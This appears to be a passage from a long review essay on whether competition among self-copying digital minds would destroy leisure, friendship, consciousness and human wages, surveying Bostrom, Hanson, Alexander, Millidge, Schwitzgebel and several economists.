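In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenthood were useful to human ancestors. In a digital economy they might only take time away from work. That work might be endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

This scenario needs fewer assumptions because it requires neither tradable modules nor any view about which designs are conscious. It still assumes that enjoyable activities cost more than they earn, that some minds can do without them, and that even small costs put a mind at a competitive disadvantage. Hanson accepts much of this, since his uploads also give up unprofitable consumption. But he thinks breaks, friendships and romance make workers more productive, so much of ordinary life would survive.

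Scott Alexander thinks the ability to edit minds removes that protection. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must eliminate everything that isn't maximally productive. If friendship matters to an employer only because human workers become less productive without it, someone has a reason to create workers who stay productive without it. Alexander's "must" is too strong, because nobody knows whether editing could remove the need for friendship without damaging the abilities that go with it.

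Small pleasures might also last a long time. If a habit reduces a line's growth by one part in a million per generation, the line takes about 690,000 generations to halve in size relative to a rival line without the habit. That is roughly 13,000 years if a generation lasts a week. Values that slow growth a lot would disappear much sooner.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says it's a mistake to judge whether the drudges would be miserable by imagining oneself in their place. Engineers could adjust a digital mind's mood with the equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of the hardware would choose whichever mood was most profitable, so whether the drudges were miserable would depend on which mood makes minds work best.

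Surveys of humans are slightly encouraging. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and report more good feelings than bad. If people are at least moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, perhaps some happiness helps minds function. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may also have evolved to signal good health and good standing in the group, in which case humans are happier than efficient work requires.

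An anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might make workers more productive in most jobs. In the bleakest case, Bostrom imagines a runner on a steep treadmill who will get her next break in 49 years, when she dies. But he allows that joyful eagerness might be the best state for work, and that workers could sit in mountaintop palaces because virtual scenery is cheap to produce, a life that could be close to paradise. He repeats that nobody knows which picture is nearer the truth, and he would like someone to keep the power to intervene in case it is the treadmill.

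*Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's page on this part of the book, records a disagreement about the palaces. One commenter argues that minds that care about their surroundings would lose out to minds that are indifferent to them and concentrate entirely on the job. Another replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. The reply addresses the resources needed to provide the scenery but not the attention that enjoying it might take.

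The same page quotes Hanson's response to people who recoil from such futures. He compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child, and says such parents should first find out how the child lives and what she thinks. If the workers were content, this would be a reasonable answer to the drudgery scenario, though the doubts about how they came to be content would remain. It doesn't answer the outsourcing scenario, because there would be nobody to ask.

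### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose to their rivals. In the usual evolutionary sense, the rivals gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the other, the eudaemonic agents keep everything they own, but their share of all wealth shrinks towards zero.

The second could happen without any theft. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids that anyone may claim, and a eudaemonic group and a group that cares only about expansion start with one each. The expanders reinvest everything and double their holdings every 10 years. The eudaemonic group spends much of its income on things its members enjoy and doubles its holdings every 20 years. After about 99 years, all the asteroids have been claimed, and the expanders have 969 while the eudaemonic group has 31.

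The eudaemonic agents end up 31 times richer than when they started, but Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, because without the expanders they would have claimed all 1,000 asteroids in about 200 years and filled them with lives worth living. He compares the expanders to a fire that consumes what others could have used.

He doesn't think a falling share is bad in itself. Unconscious robots that owned property could leave eudaemonic agents better off, he says, if they added enough to the total. If the expanders' industry had somehow made 50,000 asteroids usable, a 3% share would give the eudaemonic agents 1,500, more than they could have had alone. The outcome is therefore a disaster only if competition can't enlarge the stock of resources. Calling it a disaster also assumes that more good lives are better, and someone who thinks 31 asteroids of flourishing is enough will be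 less troubled by the outcome.

Even if the expanders are fitter, that does not seem to mean they deserve the resources, whatever one thinks of the scenarios. Bostrom answers the suggestion that it might by arguing that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, yet nobody would think this made its victory good.

### Could play survive as a signal?

The most hopeful objection starts from the effort people spend on things with no obvious use, such as dancing, joking and writing poetry. People did these things in the Stone Age, so contraception and modern wealth can't explain them. Biologists often explain showy behaviour as *costly signalling*. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry a large one, so peahens who prefer large tails get healthy mates. If wit and music are similar evidence of a good mind, competition might preserve them,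 and perhaps consciousness too, among minds that have no other use for them.

Bostrom gives three replies:

1. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but an upload reproduces by copying itself and doesn't need one.
2. Better ways of proving one's qualities may become available. A bank already prefers to see a customer's accounts than her Rolex. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities, and the certificate would be as hard to fake as a display but much cheaper.
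3. Some costly displays have no value beyond the signal. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth, and young men join in gang violence to look tough. Future minds might signal in ways like these.

The point about mates is limited, because digital minds would still have to impress employers, lenders and allies. The auditing reply is stronger because it applies to any audience, but it works only if an auditor can assess the relevant quality by inspecting the mind itself. If nobody can tell from a mind's code whether it will have good ideas next year, a record of brilliant but apparently useless work might still be the best evidence available. The reply about worthless displays shows only that signalling could survive without preserving anything good.

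The organiser of the reading group adds that many human displays aren't the most effective signals even today. A commenter answers that people probably have built-in tastes for some kinds of art and play, which persist whether or not they are still useful. Those tastes would protect play in uploads for a while, but minds designed from scratch needn't have them.

### Moloch

Alexander's longer essay *Meditations on Moloch*, also from 2014, treats the loss of art and leisure as one case of a general pattern. The title refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch stands for a civilisation that devours its own people. Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an island full of food. At first they lounge about and make great art. After a few generations the population reaches 10,000, the most the island can feed, and some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking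 for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

The general pattern is that a competition rewards one thing, and someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else. Those who make the trade pull ahead until the others either copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander sees this pattern in arms races, in cancer, and in families who need a second income to outbid each other for houses near good schools.

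He thinks that four restraints have kept such competition from destroying everything people value, and that technology threatens each of them.

| Restraint | How it works today | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | Most people can make art without starving | Copying uses up the surplus |
| Physical limits | Cruelty beyond a certain point makes workers less productive | Drugs, editing, or workers that need no food or sleep |
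| Dependence on human wishes | Firms need willing workers and satisfied customers | Machines do the work, and people without wages buy little |
| Coordination | Laws and customs prevent the worst trades | Agents grow too powerful for any law to control |

For example, a coffee plantation has to pay enough to attract pickers and grow coffee that people like. If robots can pick the beans, the owner no longer needs to attract pickers. Alexander agrees with Hanson that the present is a "dream time", but he regards what Hanson expects to follow as a nightmare in which competition may eventually eliminate even consciousness. He hopes that a single superintelligence with human values will win outright and end the competition. Bostrom proposes a similar remedy, a single decision-making power that sets the rules for everyone.

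The essay shows that a bad result can come about without anyone wanting it. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it mixes two kinds of case that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so a treaty they could trust would help them both. But some agents may not value what competition destroys, and they would have no reason to sign an agreement to protect it. Rats who love art could agree among themselves to have fewer children and keep composing, but this agreement would offer nothing to rats who never cared about art. Selection could turn the easier problem into the harder one, because the longer the competition goes on, the more rats there are who don't miss art.

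Other critics question Alexander's pessimism more broadly. *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, says he seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish, and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge traces human values to Malthusian competition. The point about selfishness is fair for humans, but a small amount of kindness protects a population only if selection doesn't remove it.

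### What might grow in an empty economy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a rich society without any conscious beings "a Disneyland with no children". In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, Alexander asks whether something worthwhile could still appear there. He assumes that agents that earn less than they could, perhaps on principle, die out within the first million years. From then on, every agent does the most profitable thing available, and free will is at best nominal. In the version he finds most vivid, the agents are tiny, extremely fast, and act almost entirely on reflex. Somebody who studied a one-metre sphere of them wouldn't recognise any trade, because the sphere would look like a region of space with strange laws of physics.

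Ordinary physics gave rise to living things, and Alexander wonders whether this new kind of physics could too. He points to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. None of the rules is about reproduction, yet some patterns can copy themselves. Patterns of economic activity might do the same, then evolve, and perhaps become intelligent. They might study the agents beneath them as humans study atoms, without ever learning that the agents were agents. He also suggests that the economy as a whole could develop something like a brain. If it arose from a series of bargains and the agents didn't control it in detail, it might have some of the freedom they lack.

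In Alexander's picture, no agent would give up income to support these creatures, so selection among the agents would not remove them. This is an ingenious way for value to survive perfect competition. But the agents, unlike the squares in Conway's game, might notice that a pattern was hurting their earnings and break it up. The creatures might also fall into their own Malthusian trap and be replaced by another layer of tiny agents. Alexander says the essay "fell into total crackpottery" and that the second half should have been a science fiction story. It has very little weight as an argument about the future, but it does show that an economy without conscious workers need not stay empty forever.

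### Competition in a solved world

One hope is that minds with enough technology would stop competing. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a "plastic" utopia, in which people can reshape their surroundings and themselves almost at will, and asks what purpose they could find when nothing is difficult. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that such a world would stay free of difficulty.

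Schwitzgebel argues that the first advanced AI that can copy itself and keep its descendants to a stable design will start an evolutionary lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. Different lineages, or branches of the same one, will then compete. Minds with no interest in reproduction can't opt out of this competition, because the growing lineages will want the same resources. In his example, an owner may wish to turn a mountain into candy, but ten thousand other superintelligences will have different plans for it.

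Expansion into space would only postpone the problem. Bostrom notes in his 2004 paper that colonising in every direction at the speed of light would add resources at a rate that grows with the square of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of such an expansion, that rate would quadruple, while a population that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold.

Schwitzgebel therefore agrees with Bostrom and Alexander that competition is hard to escape, and he thinks a world without it would be unstable because a single fast-growing lineage could start it again. But he doesn't think competition has to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. Sexual selection might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, selection between groups might favour loyalty, and superintelligences might work together on vast and beautiful projects. They would also have something important to strive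 for. Bostrom's point about asexual copying weakens the hope for artistic taste, unless digital minds choose partners and combine their designs, but cooperation can still help minds prosper however they reproduce. So we can't infer which values would survive from the return of competition alone.

### Would consciousness earn its keep?

The loss of consciousness is the most extreme of these outcomes and the hardest to assess. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear, since an advanced mind might be better motivated by an explicit representation of its goals. He then considers the loss of all experience. He thinks this is most likely with AI that people design from scratch, but says uploads could also lose consciousness by modifying themselves until they no longer resembled human brains. Carlsmith compares consciousness in a competitive economy to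 a holiday, which a demanding employer might cut because it does not increase output.

The comparison assumes that consciousness uses resources beyond those a mind needs for useful work. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander takes seriously the possibility that it doesn't. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable information processing, then a mind clever enough to outcompete humans will be at least as conscious as they are, and Bostrom's first scenario can't happen. If only a few kinds of useful processing produce consciousness, competition could easily favor minds without it. Alexander makes a similar distinction among human interests. Almost any goal gives a mind a reason to study physics, so some science would survive. But if art and music come mostly from the urge to signal, or are accidents of how human brains work, selection for a single purpose might eliminate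 them.

Competition could even help to preserve consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent AI might be unconscious because it would find everything easy, and only difficult tasks require conscious effort. Schwitzgebel replies that rivals of equal ability would keep life difficult. If difficult tasks do require consciousness, competing AIs would retain it. But a superintelligence might well handle difficult problems without experiencing anything, and nobody has good evidence either way.

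Philosophical arguments that software can be conscious don't settle whether uploads would stay conscious under competition. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview, Carlsmith imagines a person who opens his head and finds a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same algorithm would behave the same way and reach the same conclusions about its own experience, so it would be odd to call only the golden one conscious. This supports the idea that the material doesn't matter. Bostrom's outsourcers, however, change the algorithm, one module at a time. An upload could be fully conscious on the first day, and the argument from gold and silver wouldn't show whether she still was after outsourcing her arithmetic, language and decisions.

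AI built from scratch may never have been conscious, but a large unconscious workforce wouldn't be a tragedy in itself. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard works for the children's sake and in line with the parents' values, and an unconscious guard could do the job just as well. Bostrom's uninhabited society would come about only if the parents and children also disappeared, or lost so much of their wealth and control that the guards worked only for one another.

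## The view that competition would preserve familiar values

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human values are products of Malthusian competition. Millidge thinks Bostrom and Alexander overlook this when they treat love, play and art as luxuries that competition will eventually cut. If harsh competition could produce creatures who love their friends, the theory that it always destroys such feelings must be wrong somewhere.

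Millidge has also argued for the opposing view, that competition would not preserve familiar values. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that AIs that help humans would lose ground to AIs that only expand, just as Bostrom's eudaemonic agents do. By "AI polytheism" he means a future with many AIs of roughly similar power, which might copy themselves until they reach the limit of available energy, and by "AI monotheism" one in which a single AI controls everything. He leans towards expecting polytheism, but calls all of this highly speculative.

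Human evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that competition always destroys values, but it is much weaker evidence that competition among digital minds would preserve familiar ones. Competition has also produced millions of other species, and people naturally approve of the values of their own species.

### Why one design need not win everything

Millidge's first example is plankton, which live on sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere and multiply until resources run short. According to *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, the sunlit ocean contains more than 150,000 species of eukaryotic plankton (those whose cells have a nucleus). If competition always eliminated all but the best design, the sea would contain only one kind of plankton.

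The variety of plankton species puzzled biologists because, under the *competitive exclusion principle*, two species competing for a single resource can't coexist at a steady state. *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox* quotes the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson, who asked why one species of plankton doesn't outcompete all the others.

Millidge gives several reasons why no super-plankton outcompetes all other plankton, and each could apply to digital minds. Returns diminish, so a mind that is already excellent at designing chips gains little from a slight improvement. Energy is limited, so a mind that uses more of it for speed has less for memory, and no design is best at everything. New kinds of mind also create niches for others. For example, minds that write software create work for minds that find bugs.

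His other reason is *negative frequency-dependent selection*. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, define this as selection in which each individual's fitness falls as its type becomes more common. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the example of predators that learn to look for common prey, which helps prey that look unusual.

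Suppose that digital minds bid against each other for computing time, and one of them invents a new way of bidding. Let p be the share of minds that use it. For every copy that a conventional bidder leaves, a new-style bidder leaves

r = 1.3 − 0.5p

While the method is rare, hardly anyone has prepared for it. As it spreads, rivals learn to predict the bids and beat them.

| Share using the new method | Copies left for each copy a conventional bidder leaves |
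|---|---|
| 1% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 1.20 |
| 40% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.90 |

The new method spreads until 60% of minds use it, and then neither kind of bidder has an advantage. If r had stayed at 1.3, the method would have gone from 1% of minds to 99% in about 35 generations. Millidge compares this kind of selection to coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against whoever is winning.

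Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Negative frequency-dependent selection is intensified at higher population densities in protist populations*, Minter, Watts and colleagues (2015) made pairs of strains of a marine plankton species compete. Individual strains varied, but overall they did better when rare, and crowding strengthened the effect. This helps Millidge's case, since a Malthusian world is crowded. But the effect isn't universal. In an experiment on gut bacteria, *The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut*, the evolved bacteria had an advantage when rare and kept it when common. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* lists other things that can preserve variety, such as habitats that differ from place to place or change over time, so variety alone doesn't show that being rare is an advantage.

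Even where being rare is an advantage, this preserves a mixture of strategies, which isn't the same as a mixture of values. In the bidding example, 60% of a single line of copies could use the new method and the rest the old one, and all of them would want the same thing. Frequency dependence also protects cheats. Theft is most profitable when it is so rare that people leave their doors unlocked, so it never quite dies out. Plankton can remain very diverse despite fierce competition, but, as Millidge acknowledges, they presumably have no values.

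### How kindness can pay

Millidge bases his argument about values mainly on the advantages of cooperation. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone. But each member would do better still by accepting help and giving none, so a lasting group also needs ways to deter cheats. He thinks many human values either encourage people to help each other or deter cheating.

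Game theorists study the problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two minds swap programs, and each can send a working program or junk. If both send working programs, each gains 3. If both send junk, each gains 1 for the effort it saved. If only one sends junk, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single swap, each mind gains more by sending junk, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after every swap there is a probability d of another, and that one of the minds plays *tit-for-tat*, which means that it starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. A partner who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − d). A partner who always cheats gains 5 once and 1 each time after that, which comes to 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well as constant cheating when

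3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/2

In other words, they must expect at least two swaps on average. A selfish agent can clearly have good reason to cooperate, but the best strategy for repeated games depends on what the other players do, so Millidge goes too far in calling a forgiving version of tit-for-tat optimal.

He argues that many mammals have drives suited to this kind of life. Affection leads them to help friends who will later help them. Curiosity and play lead them to explore, which any learner has to do. Anger makes them punish cheats. He argues that even envy is useful, because a member who becomes far more powerful than the rest can ignore any bargain with them.

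In humans, culture builds on these drives. Ideas such as duty, honour and charity, and later liberalism and democracy, let large numbers of people work together. Each generation makes these ideas more abstract before passing them on. Millidge expects societies of AIs to invent something similar. The AIs would have a head start because language models already understand these values well from the large amount people have written about them.

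This explains why cooperation is common, but selection for restraint can also produce horrible behavior. In *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists killed off any group of insects that grew too large and gave better conditions to groups that stayed small. They hoped to breed insects that had fewer young, but they bred cannibals that ate other insects' young so they could have more of their own. Alexander thinks selection between groups works much better when a group has shared rules and can punish those who break them, as the immune system does with cancer cells. That supports Millidge's point about anger, but the outcome then depends on which rules the group happens to have.

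### Slack and drift

In his essay on Moloch, Alexander counts spare resources among the things that protect art and leisure from competition. Millidge disagrees. He thinks *slack*, the freedom to do something other than compete, mostly produces drift. Most changes to a well-adapted creature make it less fit, so a population under little pressure tends to develop strange habits that its members don't value.

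His distrust comes partly from thinking about why successful organisations decay. In a separate essay, Millidge (2026) argues that once a company or state is safe from outsiders, its members have more to gain by competing with each other. A Roman emperor could lose a remote province to the Goths without much effect on his life, but a popular general might march on Rome and kill him, so it was rational for the emperor to get rid of good generals.

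Millidge models the process with cooperators as prey and free-riders as predators. The cooperators build up a surplus, and the free-riders later multiply and consume it. Because of this delay, an organisation can grow well past the size it can sustain and then collapse. Hanson similarly says in *Earth A Status Report*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to Alexander's Moloch essay, that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for this kind of rot.

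Alexander argues for slack in the 2020 essay by imagining a planet of eyeless animals. An eye there needs three parts, which have to evolve in order and do nothing until all three are present. Each part also increases the animal's food needs by 1%. Under perfect competition, an animal with only the first part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, its descendants might survive long enough to evolve the other two parts. With no competition, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes wouldn't spread. The fittest animals therefore evolve under an intermediate level of competition.

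An animal cannot create slack for itself by competing less, because it would lose to the others, but a group with rules can sometimes create slack for its members. Universities, for example, compete to produce good research, and may do better if they give some researchers tenure instead of judging them every year on how much they publish.

The eyes are a reason to doubt that constant pressure produces even the best competitors, but they don't show that slack leads to art or friendship. Millidge's argument seems to me to have a larger gap, because he treats a loss of fitness as a loss of value, and he and Alexander disagree about whether the two go together. A retired accountant who takes up watercolours is using her spare time for something she wants, not drifting at random, even if competition among her ancestors shaped what she wants.

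Human history isn't a clean test of perfect competition either. If the historian of Rome is right that farming societies seldom reached their Malthusian limit, much of human culture developed while people had at least some resources beyond subsistence.

### When cooperation would produce values like ours

Millidge doesn't expect competition to produce cooperative values everywhere. He gives six conditions.

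| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A dictator has no need to bargain |
| Gains from trade | Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to agree on |
| Cheating that is possible but controllable | Many values exist to prevent it |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | A cheat who never meets anyone twice loses nothing by cheating |
| Communication | Agents need it to make agreements and organise |
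| Limited computing power | Agents rely on simple rules when they can't work out every case |

He isn't sure that AIs would meet them. They might differ enormously in power, though he points out that an AI can be stronger than any other and still weaker than the rest combined. If one AI has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each, it can beat any one of them but not four together. In his essay on polytheism, Millidge expects such alliances to keep a few strong AIs in balance, unless one pulls ahead too quickly for the others to respond.

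A balance of power among strong minds may do little for weaker ones. In the online discussion after Millidge's talk, a commenter suggested that competition had made humans good to others of similar power, but that human treatment of other animals was not encouraging.

AIs might also have less to trade than humans, who want many different things at different times. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers have much less to offer each other.

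Some of Millidge's doubts are about AIs that cooperate too well. If they can read each other's thoughts directly, cheating may become impossible. He thinks this might be good, but a lot of human morality would lose its purpose. AIs might also merge into "super-minds" with parts as specialised as liver cells, as single cells once joined to form animals. He suggests that a super-mind would need values with broad appeal to persuade other minds to join, as liberalism brought together people who disagreed about much else.

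A commenter pointed out that a bargain could preserve some of a weaker mind's values without requiring any kindness. A super-mind that wants paperclips could absorb a mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power. The combined mind would then care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and each side might get more of what it wanted. The liver cell is also an odd image for an optimist to use, since a society of such specialised parts sounds very like Bostrom's colonies of modules.

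Finally, AIs might not need moral rules. Stealing is usually a bad idea because other people retaliate, and "thou shalt not steal" saves people from having to work this out each time. A mind with enough computing power could calculate when stealing would benefit it. It might conclude that stealing never would, but Millidge says it still wouldn't have values in the moral philosophers' sense.

### Friendship as an end and as a tool

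One commenter thinks this last problem would arise long before superintelligence, because even ordinary people drop habits that stop being useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched soon after somebody recommended another. A mind that is friendly only because friendliness is useful can give it up just as easily. Real friendship, which means caring about the friend for her own sake, can survive after it stops being useful.

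Humans evolved feelings such as affection, curiosity and anger, perhaps because their ancestors could not have evolved a good grasp of strategy. An AI that understands strategy could work out when to act like a friend, when to explore and when to punish without having those feelings. If someone can edit them out without losing the useful behaviour, they may not last, even though they helped primates in small groups.

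The same commenter also describes "zombie dynamics", in which an AI that gets more chips runs more copies of itself, which then try to get more chips. While humans have to win over allies who have interests of their own, a mind that can copy itself can create allies, and these may need little persuasion to work together if they keep the original's goals.

A defender of Millidge might reply that if minds can inspect each other, sincere loyalty could win the best contracts, because a partner who would never betray anyone is more valuable than one who keeps reconsidering whether to cooperate. But minds might achieve the same reliability with software that makes it impossible to break an agreement, and competition would then reward trustworthiness whether or not anybody felt loyal.

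Other commenters accept that human drives have evolutionary explanations but doubt that evolution would produce the same drives again. One imagines intelligent, social tool-users whose instincts differ from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another can imagine machines with trust, reputations and even something like affection, but sees no reason to expect humans, or machines capable of experience, to be included. Like Bostrom, this commenter draws a comparison with corporations, and would regard a world containing only corporations as dead.

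Millidge's critic on friendship agrees with him that slack doesn't systematically produce goodness, but says that neither competition nor any other natural force does. The reply, apparently from Millidge himself, mostly accepts this. According to the reply, competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but the result depends on the circumstances. Cooperation may well be common among AIs, but it might not involve humans or resemble what people now consider good. This position is easier to defend than the idea that competition will preserve human values, but much less reassuring.

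In the talk, Millidge tentatively suggests that as many AIs as possible should start out with decent values, even if the details differ, because they would have good reason to unite against the few that didn't. He also hopes that brain–computer interfaces will let humans take part in AI society. One commenter expects humans to be dead by then, arguing that people often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them, and that selfish minds that copy themselves quickly would exploit this.

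## Would copies outrun resources, and who would receive the income?

Digital minds can act on their values only if they have something left after paying their running costs. Most of the writers discussed so far accept that unrestricted copying would greatly lower wages. This wouldn't necessarily make everybody poor, because wages aren't the only kind of income.

### Sixty for the copies, forty for the owners

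In the small model, labour received half of all output because a was 1/2. With a = 0.6, labour receives 60%. If the economy produces 100 units a year and a mind costs 1 unit a year to run, copying stops at 60 minds, and each earns 1 unit a year. The other 40 units go to whoever owns the scarce resource X.

The owners might be humans, companies, governments or digital minds. A single mind that owned all of X would have an income of 40 times subsistence, while 60 copies around it had nothing beyond subsistence. So free copying impoverishes minds that live by wages, but it doesn't determine how the owners use their 40% of output. They could spend it on art or on their families. They could also use it to run 40 more non-working minds at subsistence, or four at ten times subsistence.

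The figure of 40 is only an illustration. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell writes that owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income. He presumes that this share would rise to 100% if technology approached its limits and robot factories and solar panels filled the world. The difference between that result and the example here, in which copies receive 60%, is largely a matter of bookkeeping. A company that owned the copies would record the 60 units as running costs. Apart from interest on the hardware, the economy's net income would then be the 40 units that go to resource owners. Whether the 60 units are income or upkeep depends on whether the copies are counted as people.

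### Would owners who spend lose out?

The 40 units can support things worth having only if owners who spend money on such things keep their holdings. Trammell gives a reason to doubt that they would. At present, when rich people save more, they add machines faster than the population adds workers to use them, so the return on machines falls and wages rise. Once machines can do all the work, this stops happening, and the people who save the most keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

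Suppose two equally rich families each earn 20% a year on their wealth. One reinvests 90% of its earnings and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After a century the thrifty family is about 1,100 times richer than the other. A family that squanders its fortune can't earn it back by working, since its labour is worth so little. Trammell expects the rich to respond with trusts that stop their heirs from spending too fast, and notes that AI agents may find it easier than humans to commit themselves to such a plan.

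Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the spiral requires firms to replace workers with equipment very readily when wages rise, and most studies find that they don't. Trammell agrees about the past and cites a review of 2,419 estimates that supports Albrecht's point. But all those estimates come from economies in which machines need workers, so they provide little evidence about an economy in which a machine is a worker.

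A better objection comes from the small model itself. The thrifty family gets ahead by buying new machines. Once copying reaches its limit, another copy costs as much as it earns, so nobody gets ahead by making one. Only X is then worth accumulating, and its supply is fixed. An owner who spends all her rent but never sells any X will keep the same share of it. Owners who consume their income therefore fall behind while the economy is expanding, and may have only a small share of X when expansion stops, but they can keep that share afterward as long as nobody takes it and there is no unclaimed X for their rivals to acquire.

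Secure property is a strong assumption. A commenter on Trammell's essay, drawing on an argument of Millidge's, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because fast technical change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AIs would know better than humans which kinds to buy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries about what human owners would do with their wealth. Throughout history the rich have needed other people to work and fight for them. Carvalho explores an extreme case in which AI and robots end that dependence, so owners lose any incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, not the most likely outcome.

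Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, gives a more hopeful forecast in *Life after work*. It expects even small holdings of capital to grow enough for a comfortable retirement, but concedes that people with almost no capital might starve. That exception covers many people, since about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, according to Trammell, and 42% own no shares.

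### How machines could raise wages and then lower them

Nearly all humans start out dependent on wages to some degree, so how wages change before equilibrium also matters. In his paper on growth with machine intelligence, Hanson derives falling wages from diminishing returns and also explains why machines have mostly raised wages until now.

He imagines a long list of jobs, in order of how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs at the bottom of the list and humans do the rest. Doing any one job well makes all the others more valuable, as good roads make lorry drivers more productive. Cheap computers in some jobs therefore raise the value of human work in the others. At the border between the two groups, an employer must be indifferent between a human and a machine. If a human there is five times as productive as a machine, the human earns five times as much:

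human wage = machine wage × human advantage in the border job

Suppose a machine worker earns $10,000 a year and humans are 5 times as productive as machines in jobs at the border, so humans earn $50,000. Over the next two years, computer prices halve, and machine pay falls with them to $5,000. Computers also take over more jobs, which moves the border up to jobs where humans are 12 times as productive, so human pay rises to $60,000. But if no job gives humans an advantage of more than 12, the advantage at the border can't grow any further. Two years later, machine pay is $2,500 and human pay is $30,000. Human pay then halves every two years along with machine pay.

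Hanson shows that machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years if, when jobs are ranked by humans' advantage over machines, that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Once machines can do every job and output is doubling every 18 months, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

Hanson describes two ways human incomes could still rise. Customers might insist on human service for its own sake. If such work kept a 5% share of output, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with it. Humans could also own a constant fraction of all capital, and their incomes would then soar even as their wages collapsed. These results are less certain than they look because Hanson doesn't say what causes the diminishing returns he assumes. Economists who drop that assumption reach a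 different conclusion about human wages.

### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands, so computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

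In Restrepo's model, a human wage settles at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose a unit of compute produces $1 of output a year and it takes 60,000 units to replace a lawyer. Employers will pay her at most $60,000, and she will earn close to that because hiring her frees 60,000 units for other work. People in supplementary jobs that aren't automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise those jobs would be automated too.

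The wage then stays the same while the economy grows. A thousand such lawyers are equivalent to 60 million units of compute. If machines supply another 60 million, the lawyers receive half of all income; if machines supply 5.94 billion, the lawyers receive 1%, though each still earns $60,000. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income falls towards zero and that nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also expects the share to approach zero, but describes ways it might settle at a few per cent, for instance if people still pay a handful of star entertainers.

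Restrepo argues that human workers' total wages must be at least as high after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as before it. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they don't, they must be earning at least that much outside it.

This argument fails if the zone needs something scarce. Suppose a village farms 1,000 acres by the old methods, and data centres bid the rent on those acres above the value of the harvest. Villagers who rent their land can't carry on as before, while those who own it can lease it out and live better than they ever did by farming. Restrepo acknowledges the problem, though he thinks AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, which is true for the village as a whole but doesn't help a tenant.

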